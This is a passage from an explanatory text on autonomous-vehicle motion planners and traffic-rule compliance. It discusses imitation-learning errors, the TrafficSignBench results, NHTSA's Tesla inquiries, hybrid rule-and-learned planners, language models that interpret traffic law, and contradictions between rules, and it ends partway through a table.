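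The score can also come from a person. In Wayve's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a real car learned to follow a lane, and its reward was the distance it drove before the safety driver took control. The researchers did not have to define good lane-keeping, because the safety driver judged it by deciding when to intervene. Learning about red lights this way would be dangerous, and developers train in simulation for most purposes. The planner then learns how simulated drivers react, and real drivers may react differently.

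### Small errors that grow

A planner trained by imitation has mostly seen the road from positions that competent drivers keep to. If a small steering error leaves the car half a metre too close to the kerb, the planner's next choice is less reliable because few recordings start from there, and a second error may take the car somewhere even less familiar.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the expected number of errors made by a system trained by imitation can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a planner makes *T* = 600 decisions in a minute and errs with probability ε = 1/10,000 in familiar situations. If errors did not affect later decisions, the planner would make an average of ε*T* = 0.06 errors. In the worst case, the first error puts the car in a situation where every later decision is wrong too. An early error then spoils nearly all 600 decisions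 and a late one only a few, so the expected number of bad decisions is about ε*T*²/2 = 18, or 300 times as many. Real cars usually do better, since a planner that has learned how can easily correct a small offset in a lane.

Developers can teach a planner to recover when the car strays from the demonstrated path. For each frame in their training data, Smirnova and colleagues generated a second view with the car 1 metre to one side and pointing 5 degrees off course. They kept the original trajectory as the correct answer, so the planner learned to steer back to it. This method teaches recovery only from the displacements that developers choose to generate, and not from errors such as entering a roundabout much too fast.

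This problem affects reinforcement learning less because the planner is trained in the situations its own mistakes produce. Only a closed-loop test will reveal the problem in a planner trained by imitation.

### Copying the drivers' offences

Imitation also reproduces what drivers do wrong. More than a fifth of the vehicles in the motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues checked broke the speed rule at some point, and a model that imitated those drivers perfectly would break it about as often.

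Training pushes a model to copy the speeding in its data. A recorded driver doing 56 km/h in a 50 km/h zone covers 46.7 metres in three seconds. A model that keeps to the limit predicts 41.7 metres, and the loss function treats the 5-metre difference as an error to be corrected.

Strictly filtering the recordings to keep only law-abiding driving would discard most of the data, because most of the vehicles in them broke at least one rule. The filter could also remove some of the most useful scenes, such as a driver crossing a solid white line to get round an obstruction, if it did not account for the exception. Such a filter is itself a set of written rules, so a developer who chose learning to avoid formalising the traffic code would have to formalise much of it anyway.

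### Testing planners on traffic signs

*TrafficSignBench* tests how serious these problems are for one part of the traffic code, and whether training can fix them. Smirnova and colleagues wrote checkers for 34 traffic signs in MetaDrive, an open-source driving simulator. They took the signs' meanings from the Russian traffic code and left out signs that only warn or inform. Most of the signs have equivalents in other countries, from 84% in France to 97% in Britain and 100% in Turkey.

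Some of the signs only end a restriction or duplicate another sign's effect, so the 34 signs give 29 types of scenario. Six types concern priority, such as yielding at crosswalks and roundabouts. Four concern speed limits, eight concern blocked or reserved lanes, and eleven concern routing, such as no-entry signs and prohibited turns. For each type, the researchers placed signs on 100 fragments of real Moscow street maps and made ten versions of each, varying the traffic, starting speed and other conditions. They reserved 20 of every 100 maps for testing, which gives 29 × 20 × 10 = 5,800 test scenes.

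All the tests are closed-loop, and their scenes make it hard for a planner to obey the rules by luck. In a yielding test, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car arrives. In a routing test, the forbidden street is the shortest way to the destination.

The main measure, the joint score, is the percentage of drives in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Obedience alone would be a poor measure because a car that gets stuck or crashes before finishing a turn may have broken no rule yet. The overall score weights all 29 scenario types equally.

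| Planner | Source of its behaviour | Joint score, standard version | Joint score with explicit sign constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Hand-written formula | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning, rewarded for completing routes | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 | Imitation learning | 5.9% | 67.3% |

Four variants of the Intelligent Driver Model with different constants scored between 8.8% and 9.0%, the best results among the standard planners. None of the standard planners, hand-written or learned, had explicit access to the rules on the signs, so the scores do not show that either approach is better. A human driver who could not see a no-entry sign would also take the shortest street. The low scores show that ordinary training and car-following formulas do not by themselves make planners obey signs, but not that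 the planners are incapable of it.

The last column of the table supports this reading. The researchers left the underlying planners unchanged and added hand-written constraints that apply within the area a sign governs, such as braking hard before a stop line. With these constraints, CaRL rose from the lowest score in the table to the highest.

### Teaching a planner to obey

Smirnova and colleagues then used the constrained planners to produce demonstrations for training PlanT-2. They ran eight of these planners on each of the 23,200 training scenes and discarded every drive that broke the sign's rule or failed to arrive. They ranked the remaining drives by speed and comfort, with more weight on speed, and kept up to two per scene, which left 36,828 demonstrations. They fine-tuned PlanT-2 on about four fifths of these and used the rest to check its progress.

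The researchers also added inputs to the planner for each sign's identity and a memory of the sign currently in force, so that a speed limit would still apply after the car had passed the sign. These and a new speed output increased the number of parameters by only 0.4%.

Fine-tuning raised PlanT-2's joint score from 5.9% to 72.3%, with no hand-written constraints acting on the planner during the tests. PlanT-2 came within 8 points of the best constrained planner overall, and it scored higher than all the constrained planners in scenes with blocked or reserved lanes, at 90.8%. It did worst on priority, where it scored 57.2% and the best constrained planner scored 82.6%, and on routing, where it scored 58.4% against 68.5%.

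In most of the remaining failures, the car obeyed the sign but never reached its destination. This happened in 1,430 of the 5,800 test drives (24.7%), while the car broke the sign's rule in 198 (3.4%). With one sign, the car always obeyed but completed only 36% of its drives, because it often collided or left the road on difficult maps. Violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, where the car obeyed the rule about 81% of the time. Both require the car to judge what other people are about to do, and traffic rules that depend on such judgments were also the hardest to turn into formulas.

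A further test checked whether the planner was responding to the signs or had just become more cautious. The researchers replayed 580 of the scenes with the signs' identities removed, so the car could still detect an object at the roadside but not tell which sign it was. The joint score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, and obedience alone fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Removing the identities would not have affected general caution, so the planner must have learned to act on the signs. The exception was crosswalks, where obedience stayed at 100%, presumably because the road markings and pedestrians were still visible.

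The obedience figures in this test are hard to reconcile with those for the full test set, where the same planner obeyed 96.6% of signs overall and only about 81% at crosswalks. The gap is probably too wide to be due to chance, and the two tests may count obedience differently. This discrepancy does not undermine the main result, because the 57-point fall in the joint score comes from comparing the same scenes with and without sign identity.

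A learned planner can therefore follow traffic rules if its training teaches them. In this case, though, the training depended on written rules, because people wrote the constraints that produced the demonstrations and the checkers that selected them. If a legislature introduced a 35th sign, a developer would have to write its constraint and checker, generate new demonstrations and train the planner again. The training takes little compute, since one graphics processor was enough here, but the developer can no longer point to the line of code that makes the car follow a given rule.

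### Why ordinary scores can mislead

The usual measures of driving barely showed how badly these planners handled signs before fine-tuning. CaRL reached its destination in 73.7% of drives, more often than any other standard planner, but it had the lowest joint score and completed only 2.9% of its drives legally. The fine-tuned PlanT-2 reached its destination about as often, in 74.8% of drives, but completed 72.3% legally.

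Smirnova and colleagues used Spearman's coefficient to compare rankings of nine planners, the eight standard ones and the fine-tuned PlanT-2. The coefficient is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. It was −0.23 between the joint score and the destination rate, and −0.20 between the joint score and the driving score, a composite measure common in simulator benchmarks. The driving score did reflect fine-tuning, rising from 28.6 to 74.2 for PlanT-2, but it did not predict how the other planners ranked on the joint score.

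Collision rate was a much better guide, with a coefficient of −0.93, so planners that crashed less tended to have higher joint scores. This is plausible because in many of the scenes a convoy or a pedestrian crosses the car's path, and failing to yield can cause a collision. For routing signs the relationship disappeared (0.07), because a car can drive the wrong way down a one-way street without hitting anyone. The sample is also small, with only nine planners, five of which are versions of the same car-following formula. The safest conclusion is that developers have to test a rule to know whether a planner obeys it.

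The benchmark has limits that matter for real cars. The simulator gave the fine-tuned planner each sign as data, so the planner never had to find one behind a lorry or read it in the rain. Each scene tested one target rule, and the results do not show what the planner would do if two signs conflicted. The benchmark did not test rules without signs, including much of the law on right of way. The fine-tuned planner was also trained on the same 29 types of scenario used in the test, although on different maps.

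### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

On public roads, driving software has to detect traffic signals as well as obey them. On 7 October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Tesla cars with Full Self-Driving engaged. The evaluation covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA (2025) had linked 58 incidents to the software, including 14 that involved a crash or fire. The incidents injured 23 people and killed no one.

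The reports mostly describe two kinds of violation. In the first, the car runs a red light, fails to stop fully for it or misreads it. NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report of this kind, and six further reports of crashes after a Tesla entered a junction on red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. In the second, the car enters an oncoming lane, crosses a double yellow line or tries to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs.

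These reports show that the violations happen, but not that learning caused them. Some complaints allege that the car displayed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which suggests a fault in perception. But in at least some cases the car apparently stopped completely and then drove on while the light was still red, so it probably had noticed the junction. The investigation also covers every version of the software, including those from before Tesla replaced its hand-written code for city streets.

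Tesla has the data that could separate these causes. By 3 December, when NHTSA (2025) formally asked the company for information, complaints had risen to 62. For each crash, the regulator asked how the software had classified the signals and markings, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what movement the software had planned. It also asked how many miles the cars had driven with the software engaged, which is needed to compare how often the software and human drivers run red lights.

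Tesla classifies the software as a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention, which leaves the driver responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA's investigation is therefore also examining whether the car warns drivers of what it is about to do and whether they have time to stop it.

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, reported a second extension in February, which moved the deadline for crash data to 9 March. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records another partial extension on 20 March. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* runs past mid-October 2026 and lists no step in the investigation after its opening, so it appears to be still at the preliminary stage, with no finding of a defect. In March 2026, NHTSA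 upgraded a separate investigation, into how the software handles reduced visibility, to an engineering analysis.

A newer complaint concerns speeding, the offence that imitation would most obviously copy. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The evidence so far is three videos and a count of four incidents, with no crashes. The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Even if the allegation is true, the videos alone could not establish the cause, because a planner that had copied speeding drivers would look the same from outside the car as one that had missed the school-zone sign.

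## Ways of combining rules with learned models

In TrafficSignBench, hand-written constraints could override a learned planner near signs. Hybrid planners can also use rules to score the trajectories that a model proposes, to choose whether a rule-based or a learned planner drives, or to define the reward during training. In some recent designs, a language model takes the traffic code as input and generates guidance for the planner. An override can block an unlawful trajectory just before the car moves, while a reward during training only makes one less likely.

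### A benchmark on which rules beat learning

Several of these designs were tested on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test scene lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the true positions and speeds of everything around it, so perception errors don't affect the results. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive test, they follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they brake if the car pulls out in front of them.

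The scoring program gives each scene up to 100 points. It averages marks for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and time to collision, then multiplies the result by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the road, driving against the traffic or making no progress. One of these failures usually reduces the score to zero. The score has no separate term for running a red light or failing to give way, so a high score shows competent driving but only partly shows that the car obeyed the traffic code.

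*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on Val14, a selection of 1,118 of these scenes. In the reactive test, the Intelligent Driver Model, then more than twenty years old, scored 77, and the best of three learned planners from earlier research scored 72. The paper's own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 and became the core of the entry that won that year's nuPlan competition.

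PDM-Closed is a modest extension of the Intelligent Driver Model. It finds the centre line of its route and generates 15 trajectories along it, one for each combination of five target speeds (20% to 100% of the limit) and three sideways positions (on the line, or a metre to either side). It simulates each trajectory for four seconds, assuming that all other road users keep their current speed and direction, then scores the results and follows the best trajectory. If even that trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

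The comparison somewhat favored PDM-Closed, because its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's. A learned planner has also since scored higher. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a reactive score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which was trained purely by reinforcement learning in simulation, against 92.1 for PDM-Closed. The 2023 results are still a reason not to judge planners only by how well they predict a human driver's path, since the learned planners tested then did this better than PDM-Closed but drove worse.

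Dauner and colleagues also built PDM-Hybrid, in which a learned model corrected PDM-Closed's trajectory. The corrections applied only to the part of the trajectory more than two seconds ahead, and the simulator's controller used only the first two seconds, so the learned model did not affect where the car went. The score for matching the human driver's path doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop scores stayed the same.

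PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, which matters little in ordinary traffic but a great deal when something blocks the road. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduced interPlan, a harder set of nuPlan scenes with roadworks, crashed cars, jaywalkers and stationary vehicles to overtake. PDM-Closed scores about 41 on interPlan.

### Checking and scoring what the planners propose

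Mosaic runs two planners side by side, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\*. FlowDrive\* is a neural network that generates trajectories, with some rule-based selection added afterwards. Each planner produces one trajectory. A shared check rejects any trajectory predicted to lead to a collision that would be the car's fault, and a scoring function picks the better of those that remain. If both fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

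The scoring function multiplies five numbers between 0 and 1:

score = collision × road × direction × progress gate × performance

The first three fall below 1 if the car would touch something, leave the road or drive against the traffic. The progress gate penalises a car that barely moves, covering less than a fifth of the distance expected at its current speed. Performance is a weighted average:

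performance = (2 × comfort + 5 × progress + 7 × time to collision) / 14

Le Large and colleagues tested the whole system on Val14 and then removed parts of it. All the figures are for the reactive test.

| Configuration | Score | Collisions the car caused | Time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners with the check | 93.98 | 14 | 0.08% |
| Both planners without the check | 92.82 | 35 | none |
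| FlowDrive\* with the check | 92.96 | 18 | 0.29% |
| PDM-Closed with the check | 92.15 | 17 | 0.30% |

The check prevented more than half of the collisions. A second planner also helped, because one planner often had a safe trajectory when the other did not. With both, the car needed to brake hard about a quarter as often. A full run of the benchmark took only 13% longer than with FlowDrive\* alone. On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.3, about ten points more than either planner by itself.

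Mosaic's 14 collisions in 1,118 short scenes are still a lot for a car with perfect perception. Its check compares the car's trajectory with a forecast of what other road users will do, and presumably the forecast was sometimes wrong. Mosaic also leads GIGAFLOW by only 0.2 points, so the result is better evidence that a shared check improves these two planners than that a hybrid planner must outperform a purely learned one.

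Dividing the work this way makes each decision easy to trace. A log can record that the learned trajectory failed the check at a given moment and that the car followed the rule-based one, but not why the network proposed the failed trajectory. The two trajectories scored equally in 52.5% of time steps, and Mosaic takes the learned one by default when they tie. Including these ties, the learned trajectory was preferred about 71% of the time.

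### Three proposals at a red light

A filter of this kind enforces only the rules that someone has put into it. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a red light, with the stop line 20 metres ahead and a cyclist riding slowly along the kerb in between. The junction is empty. A learned model proposes three trajectories for the next four seconds:

- **A** gives the cyclist plenty of room and drives through the red light, covering 32 metres.
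- **B** squeezes past the cyclist with half a metre to spare and stops at the line, covering 20 metres.
- **C** slows down and stays behind the cyclist, covering 12 metres.

Mosaic's check, as Le Large and colleagues describe it, would pass all three, since none of them hits anyone. At 8 m/s the car would be expected to cover 32 metres, so the progress marks are 1, 0.625 and 0.375. If all three trajectories get full marks for everything else, the scoring function gives these results:

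| Trajectory | Performance | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| A, through the red light | (2 + 5 + 7) / 14 | 1.00 |
| B, too close to the cyclist | (2 + 3.1 + 7) / 14 | 0.87 |
| C, slow but lawful | (2 + 1.9 + 7) / 14 | 0.78 |

The car would run the red light. The two unlawful trajectories come first because breaking the rules saves time and the formula rewards progress.

An engineer can correct this by adding two tests to the check, one that rejects any trajectory that crosses a stop line on red and one that rejects any that passes within, say, 1.5 metres of a cyclist. A and B then fail, and the car follows C. The design works best in cases like this, because the model needs no retraining and the new tests apply to any planner whose trajectories pass through the check. The following-distance rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety could be added in the same way.

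Now suppose the model had proposed only A and B. Both fail, so the car makes an emergency stop. Braking at 8 m/s² from 8 m/s, it stops in one second and within 4 metres, in the middle of the road and well short of the line. The car breaks no rule at the junction, but the sudden stop surprises the driver behind. Slowing down behind the cyclist was possible throughout, but the car could not choose it because the model had not proposed it.

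A rule filter can reject proposed trajectories but cannot add new ones. The car chooses from the proposed trajectories that the rules allow, and brakes if there are none. Adding a rule can leave fewer trajectories to choose from, so stricter rules make an emergency stop more likely when the proposals are poor.

A second planner helps by enlarging *P*. In this example, PDM-Closed would probably have supplied something like C, since it always generates slow trajectories as well as fast ones. It would not help behind a broken-down lorry, where the only way forward is a lane change, which it cannot generate.

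### Choosing between a rule-based and a learned planner

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rule-based planner depends on the options it can choose from. Its planner, RAD, extends PDM-Closed with more options. PDM-Closed fixes its possible paths at the start of a scene, whereas RAD recalculates them at every step and includes neighbouring lanes, even those for oncoming traffic. RAD also adds typical manoeuvres, such as swerves, taken from recorded driving. Two changes to the scoring favour progress towards the destination and allow brief departures from the lane when the road is blocked.

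RAD scored 72 on interPlan, where PDM-Closed scored 42. It also gained five points on Test14-Hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes, but researchers had built that set partly by looking for scenes where PDM-Closed failed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many supposedly hard scenes require only a lane change.

RAD-LAD combines the rule-based planner RAD with a learned planner, LAD, which is built on a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LAD receives the map and the other road users as numbers and picks a trajectory from a fixed set. This takes 43 milliseconds, or about 100 if the model first writes a few words describing the situation. LAD's trajectory and some slightly shifted copies of it are added to RAD's own candidates, and RAD scores all of these with its rules and selects one.

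Its suggestions helped only a little. The hybrid scored 74 on interPlan, two points more than RAD alone, and gained 0.04 points on Val14. Whenever the scoring rules prefer one of RAD's candidates, the written description is of a plan that the car did not follow, although Ghosh and colleagues present these descriptions as explanations of the car's behaviour.

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) switches between two planners. The rule-based PDM-Closed handles ordinary driving, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible trajectories, takes over in unusual scenes. The same rule-based function scores each planner's best trajectory as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one is poor, the car follows the other planner. If neither is poor, the choice depends on a running record of both planners' past scores. A run of excellent scores returns control to PDM-Closed. A run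 of poor scores from the learned planner usually means that the car is stuck behind something, so the learned planner stays in control to find a way out.

SAH-Drive scored 64 on interPlan. It improved most on PDM-Closed where the car had to go round something, scoring 78 against 9 for overtaking and 72 against 18 in roadworks. With jaywalkers it did no better (47 against 48). The learned planner controlled the car for 6.7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43.3% in one overtaking scene, so the switch responded to the situation roughly as intended. But SAH-Drive was slightly worse at ordinary driving, scoring 90 on Val14 against 92 for PDM-Closed, and a planning step occasionally took a full second, in which a car at 30 mph covers 13 metres.

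A system that switches between planners typically fails by picking the wrong one, and the choice matters most when both are doing badly. SAH-Drive then picks the learned planner because it might find an opportunity, whereas Mosaic brakes when both of its planners fail. SAH-Drive's choice is sensible when the car is stuck behind a parked van, but if the car has misjudged a crowded crossing, it gives control to the planner whose behaviour is harder to predict.

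Another weakness of SAH-Drive is that it softens the learned planner's more aggressive trajectories by averaging the best learned trajectory with the best rule-based one, giving more weight to whichever scores higher. If the two score equally, the result is their midpoint. Waiting behind a van and driving round it are both reasonable, but the midpoint between them may clip the van's corner.

The three systems can be compared on interPlan, with some caution because the figures come from separate papers:

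| System | Rule-based part alone | Learned part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 41 | 44 | 54 |
| SAH-Drive | 40 | 62 | 64 |
| RAD-LAD | 72 | 40 | 74 |

Every combination beat both of its parts, but SAH-Drive and RAD-LAD beat their better part by only two points. That better part was the learned planner in one and the rule-based planner in the other. Fan and colleagues justify their design by arguing that rules suit routine driving and learned models suit rare situations. RAD counts against this argument because it outscored the full SAH-Drive system on rare situations without using a neural network. PDM-Closed struggled with roadworks because it could not change lanes, a limitation that engineers could fix by hand. However, RAD's success can't be credited entirely to hand-written rules, because some of its manoeuvres come from recordings of human drivers.

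Mosaic gained the most, and its two planners performed about equally well. That fits the idea that a hybrid benefits when its planners fail in different scenes, though three systems are too few to establish it.

### Rules as a reward during training

A check on proposed trajectories can only look as far ahead as the trajectories go. For example, a car may be overtaking a long lorry on a motorway as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner looks two seconds ahead, every trajectory is lawful until the sign is less than two seconds away. By then the car is alongside the lorry and cannot get back into the right-hand lane in time.

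Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, use training to extend this foresight. Their method adapts a common form of reinforcement learning called actor-critic. Normally one neural network, the actor, chooses what to do, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Huang and colleagues replaced the actor with a conventional planner that generates a set of trajectories, discards those that are physically impossible or lead to a collision, and picks the one with the lowest cost. They kept the critic, and its estimate enters the planner's cost with a minus sign:

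cost = usual costs − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the critic's estimate of the reward from situation *s* onwards. The reward is mainly the robustness of a traffic rule, so a high value means that the car is likely to keep obeying the rule, probably with a margin. Rewards are discounted by 1% per step. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the simulated environment, a violation five seconds away still counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of an immediate one, even though the planner itself plans only two seconds ahead.

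Huang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of three rules from the German traffic code. The rules require the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, to drive no faster than traffic in the lanes to its left, and to be in the rightmost lane where a sign forbids overtaking. They left out the speed limit because an ordinary planner can enforce it by discarding trajectories that are too fast. This division seems right, since a critic is worth training only for rules that a car can become unable to obey before a check would detect a problem.

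The training scenes came from 100 recordings of German motorway traffic. The recordings lacked no-overtaking signs, so the researchers added one to each. They then mapped the critic's rating of every position on the road in a scene with the sign at 300 metres. A planner that only evaluated the rule directly began to lower its rating of the left lane 50 metres before the sign. The critic began to lower its ratings about 70 metres before the sign, and did so sooner for the left lane than for the right, which is sensible because a car in the left lane needs longer to move over.

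But twenty metres gives the car only an extra 0.8 seconds at 25 m/s. Part of the gain may also come from better information, because the critic received the distance to any sign within 100 metres, while the other planner could detect signs only within 50. Huang and colleagues report only such maps and training curves. They do not count how many violations each planner committed, so the experiment shows that the critic can anticipate problems but does not establish that the car breaks fewer rules.

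The critic also predicted rewards better for some rules than for others. For the safe distance rule, its estimates eventually explained about 90% of the variation in the rewards that followed. Its predictions stayed erratic for the rule on passing traffic to the left, which depends on what several other drivers do. They did so even though that rule had been simplified, because the recordings lacked the ramps and broad lane markings that some of its exceptions involve.

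This approach typically fails as in the stop-sign example, where the planner breaks a rule because gains on other objectives outweigh the violation. The reward gave rule robustness a weight of 10 and progress towards the destination a weight of 8, and the planner then weighs the critic's estimate against comfort and other costs. For a rule that the car must never break, engineers would still need to add a check after the planner.

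### Language models that read the traffic code

All of these designs need someone to turn the traffic code into formulas, tests or scores. Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that reduces this work by looking up encoded rules in a database and removing forbidden manoeuvres from its options. In a no-passing zone, for example, it disables lane changes for overtaking. People still have to encode the rules, whereas a large language model can work directly from the legal wording.

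Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, built such a system for Boston. They collected part of the city's traffic rules, twelve sections of Massachusetts law, two chapters of the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten driving customs. The system works in three stages:

1. The model GPT-4o examines the car's camera images and writes a short description of the scene.
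2. A search program finds the passages most similar in meaning to that description, and then the five most relevant sentences within them.
3. GPT-4o sorts the retrieved rules into legal requirements and safety advice, and judges whether each possible action, such as turning left at the current speed, is lawful and whether it is safe.

The car may take only actions that pass both tests, and the system reports which rules it relied on. The system is easier to adapt to another region because engineers would replace the documents instead of rewriting the planner.

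Cai and colleagues wrote 30 test scenarios, some of them too rare to appear in recorded driving, and compared the system's judgments with and without retrieval. They also tested it in a car on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. Retrieval helped most where the law is more permissive than common sense suggests. For example, Massachusetts allows a left turn on red from one one-way street into another, but the system judged the turn lawful only when it retrieved the relevant passage. With retrieval, it also correctly allowed the car to pass a stopped school bus on the other side of a divided road, which the version without retrieval had forbidden.

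In another, less reassuring example of theirs, a car on the main road is about to continue at a constant speed through a T-junction without signs. The system retrieved a sentence from the driver's manual telling drivers to make sure that others are yielding, "Even though you may have the legal right-of-way", and classified continuing at a constant speed as unlawful. But according to that sentence the car may have priority, and the sentence reads like advice. Without retrieval, the system had classified the same action as lawful but unsafe, which looks closer to the distinction that Cai and colleagues wanted it to draw.

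In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026) give the language model a narrower task. Their perception software turns the scene into a list of facts, such as the category, distance and speed of each object. The language model then writes three to six rules for that scene as a logic program. Each rule suggests one of nine actions and one of six speeds, and is labeled with its purpose. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of facts and rules, combines these suggestions with a few fixed safety rules. If suggestions clash, avoiding an emergency comes first, then precaution, then legal compliance and efficiency. The output is a single decision, such as "yield, slow".

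A neural network turns the decision into a trajectory. During training, it learns to associate each decision with suitable movements. The decision also adjusts the starting speed in a simple physical model of the car. These steps influence the trajectory but don't strictly force it to follow the decision, and Wei and AbdAlmageed describe no final check that the planned trajectory stops the car when the decision is to stop.

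The researchers compared the system with MomAD, an earlier learned planner, on recordings of real traffic. The collision rate, meaning the share of planned positions that would have overlapped another road user, fell from 0.09% to 0.07%, and from 0.32% to 0.07% in scenes with turns. This improvement is hard to attribute to the logic, because adding the logic without the physical model raised the collision rate slightly, to 0.11%. With both parts, the rate was 0.08% in that comparison. These measures also don't include traffic offences.

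In a closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes, the system successfully completed 21.8% and MomAD completed 18.1%. The language model needs about a second to write its rules, so in this test it updated them only every 1.5 seconds, while the solver ran ten times a second. At 30 mph, a car travels 20 metres between updates. If the new rules fail their check, the system keeps using the old ones, which may have been written for a different stretch of road.

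### Whether anything catches a misread rule

A language model in this role is most likely to fail by making a plausible mistake about the law. Wei and AbdAlmageed do check the model's rules before using them. If the rules contain a formatting error or contradict one another, the system sends the error message back to the model, which tries again until its output passes. They write that only "logically rigorous and physically safe rules" pass.

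Suppose the car is waiting to turn left at a red light in Britain, and the language model adapts an American rule that a car may turn on red after stopping if nobody is crossing. British law forbids this. The suggested action, turning left slowly, is in the permitted vocabulary, so the format is correct. Nothing contradicts it unless the model has also written a rule about stopping at red lights. The fixed safety rules don't prevent the turn, because they concern physical danger and the junction is empty. The solver then applies valid logic to a false premise and tells the car to turn.

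The solver therefore guarantees that the decision follows from the rules, but no step checks those rules against the traffic code. The language model also assigns each rule a label (emergency, precaution or legal compliance), and the solver ranks suggestions by that label, so a mislabelled rule could override a correct one.

The Boston system is more likely to avoid such a mistake because the model is given the relevant sentence when it makes its decision. This still depends on the search finding that sentence and the model interpreting it correctly, and the T-junction example suggests that the model can misinterpret a sentence even when the search finds it. No separate component checks the decision. The system names the rule it used, so a person reviewing the record can spot the error, but only after the car has acted.

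Developers could have the language model write its rules in advance and ask a traffic lawyer to approve them before any car uses them. This would catch many errors, but the model could no longer write new rules for each scene. Developers could also pass the resulting trajectory through an independent monitor, as SanDRA does with its safe-distance rule. A monitor would stop the illegal turn if someone had already formalised the rule on red lights. But a language model is most useful where nobody has formalised the law, and there the monitor would have no formula for checking the model's interpretation.

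## Where traffic rules contradict one another, and when a car may break one

Each rule that engineers formalise lets the planner follow more of the law, but it may also conflict with the other rules. The word "inconsistent" covers several problems with traffic rules, and each needs a different fix.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

Many apparent contradictions are just a rule and its exception. The Highway Code, for example, prohibits drivers from crossing a solid white line but allows them to cross one to pass a stationary vehicle. People read this as one instruction, but a program that stores two separate rules, without recording that the second is an exception to the first, will classify the same movement as both forbidden and allowed.

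Other rules are consistent as written, but a car cannot obey all of them in some situations. On almost every journey, a driver can both make way for ambulances and wait at red lights. These duties conflict when an ambulance comes up behind a car that is first in the queue at a red light and has no room to pull aside. Better drafting would help only if lawmakers had anticipated this situation and decided which duty takes priority.

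Rules also differ between jurisdictions. A car that takes the ferry from Dover to Calais has to switch from the left side of the road to the right. If its software applied both countries' rules regardless of location, no position on the road would satisfy them. Most differences are milder because one rule is stricter than the other. For example, a car that stays below 20 mph obeys the default limits for built-up areas in both Wales and England. A developer could apply the stricter rule everywhere, but the car would then hold up traffic wherever the law is looser. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, includes a principle on designing vehicles for the territory where they operate.

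Local custom can also depart from the law. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, although the Highway Code warns against treating a flash as an invitation. The law is consistent here, but if a self-driving car follows it, both the car and the driver who flashed will wait. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) turns the Highway Code's junction rules into a program and notes that what human drivers understand and do may go beyond the written rules.

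A mistake in translating the law into code can look like a fault in the law. Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Driving Decision Making of Autonomous Vehicle According to Queensland Overtaking Traffic Rules*, translated part of an Australian traffic code into logic. One rule mentions a vehicle making a U-turn "from the centre of the road", so the researchers needed a test for being at the centre. They number the lanes and count a vehicle as central if

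lane ≥ ⌊total lanes / lane⌋ and lane < total lanes

where the brackets mean rounding down. On a three-lane road, as in their example, this correctly picks out lane 2. On a two-lane road, lane 1 fails the first condition (1 is less than 2) and lane 2 fails the second. No vehicle on such a road is ever at the centre, so the part of the rule about U-turns never applies there, although the Queensland legislation contains no such gap.

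### Why a contradiction stops the planner

Suppose a car is driving along a British street with a solid white line to its right, and a parked van takes up 2 metres of its 3.5-metre lane. The car is 1.9 metres wide (all figures are invented). An engineer has given the planner three rules: do not cross the solid line, do not stop in the lane, and do not touch the parked van. All three are hard constraints, meaning the planner must discard any trajectory that breaks one.

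The planner may choose only trajectories that obey all three rules on the line, on stopping and on the van. The gap beside the van is 1.5 metres, so the car has to cross the line by at least 0.4 metres to get past.

| Rules the car obeys | What it does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Line and van | Stops behind the van | Do not stop in the lane |
| Stopping and van | Drives round the van | Do not cross the line |
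| Line and stopping | Drives into the van | Do not touch the van |

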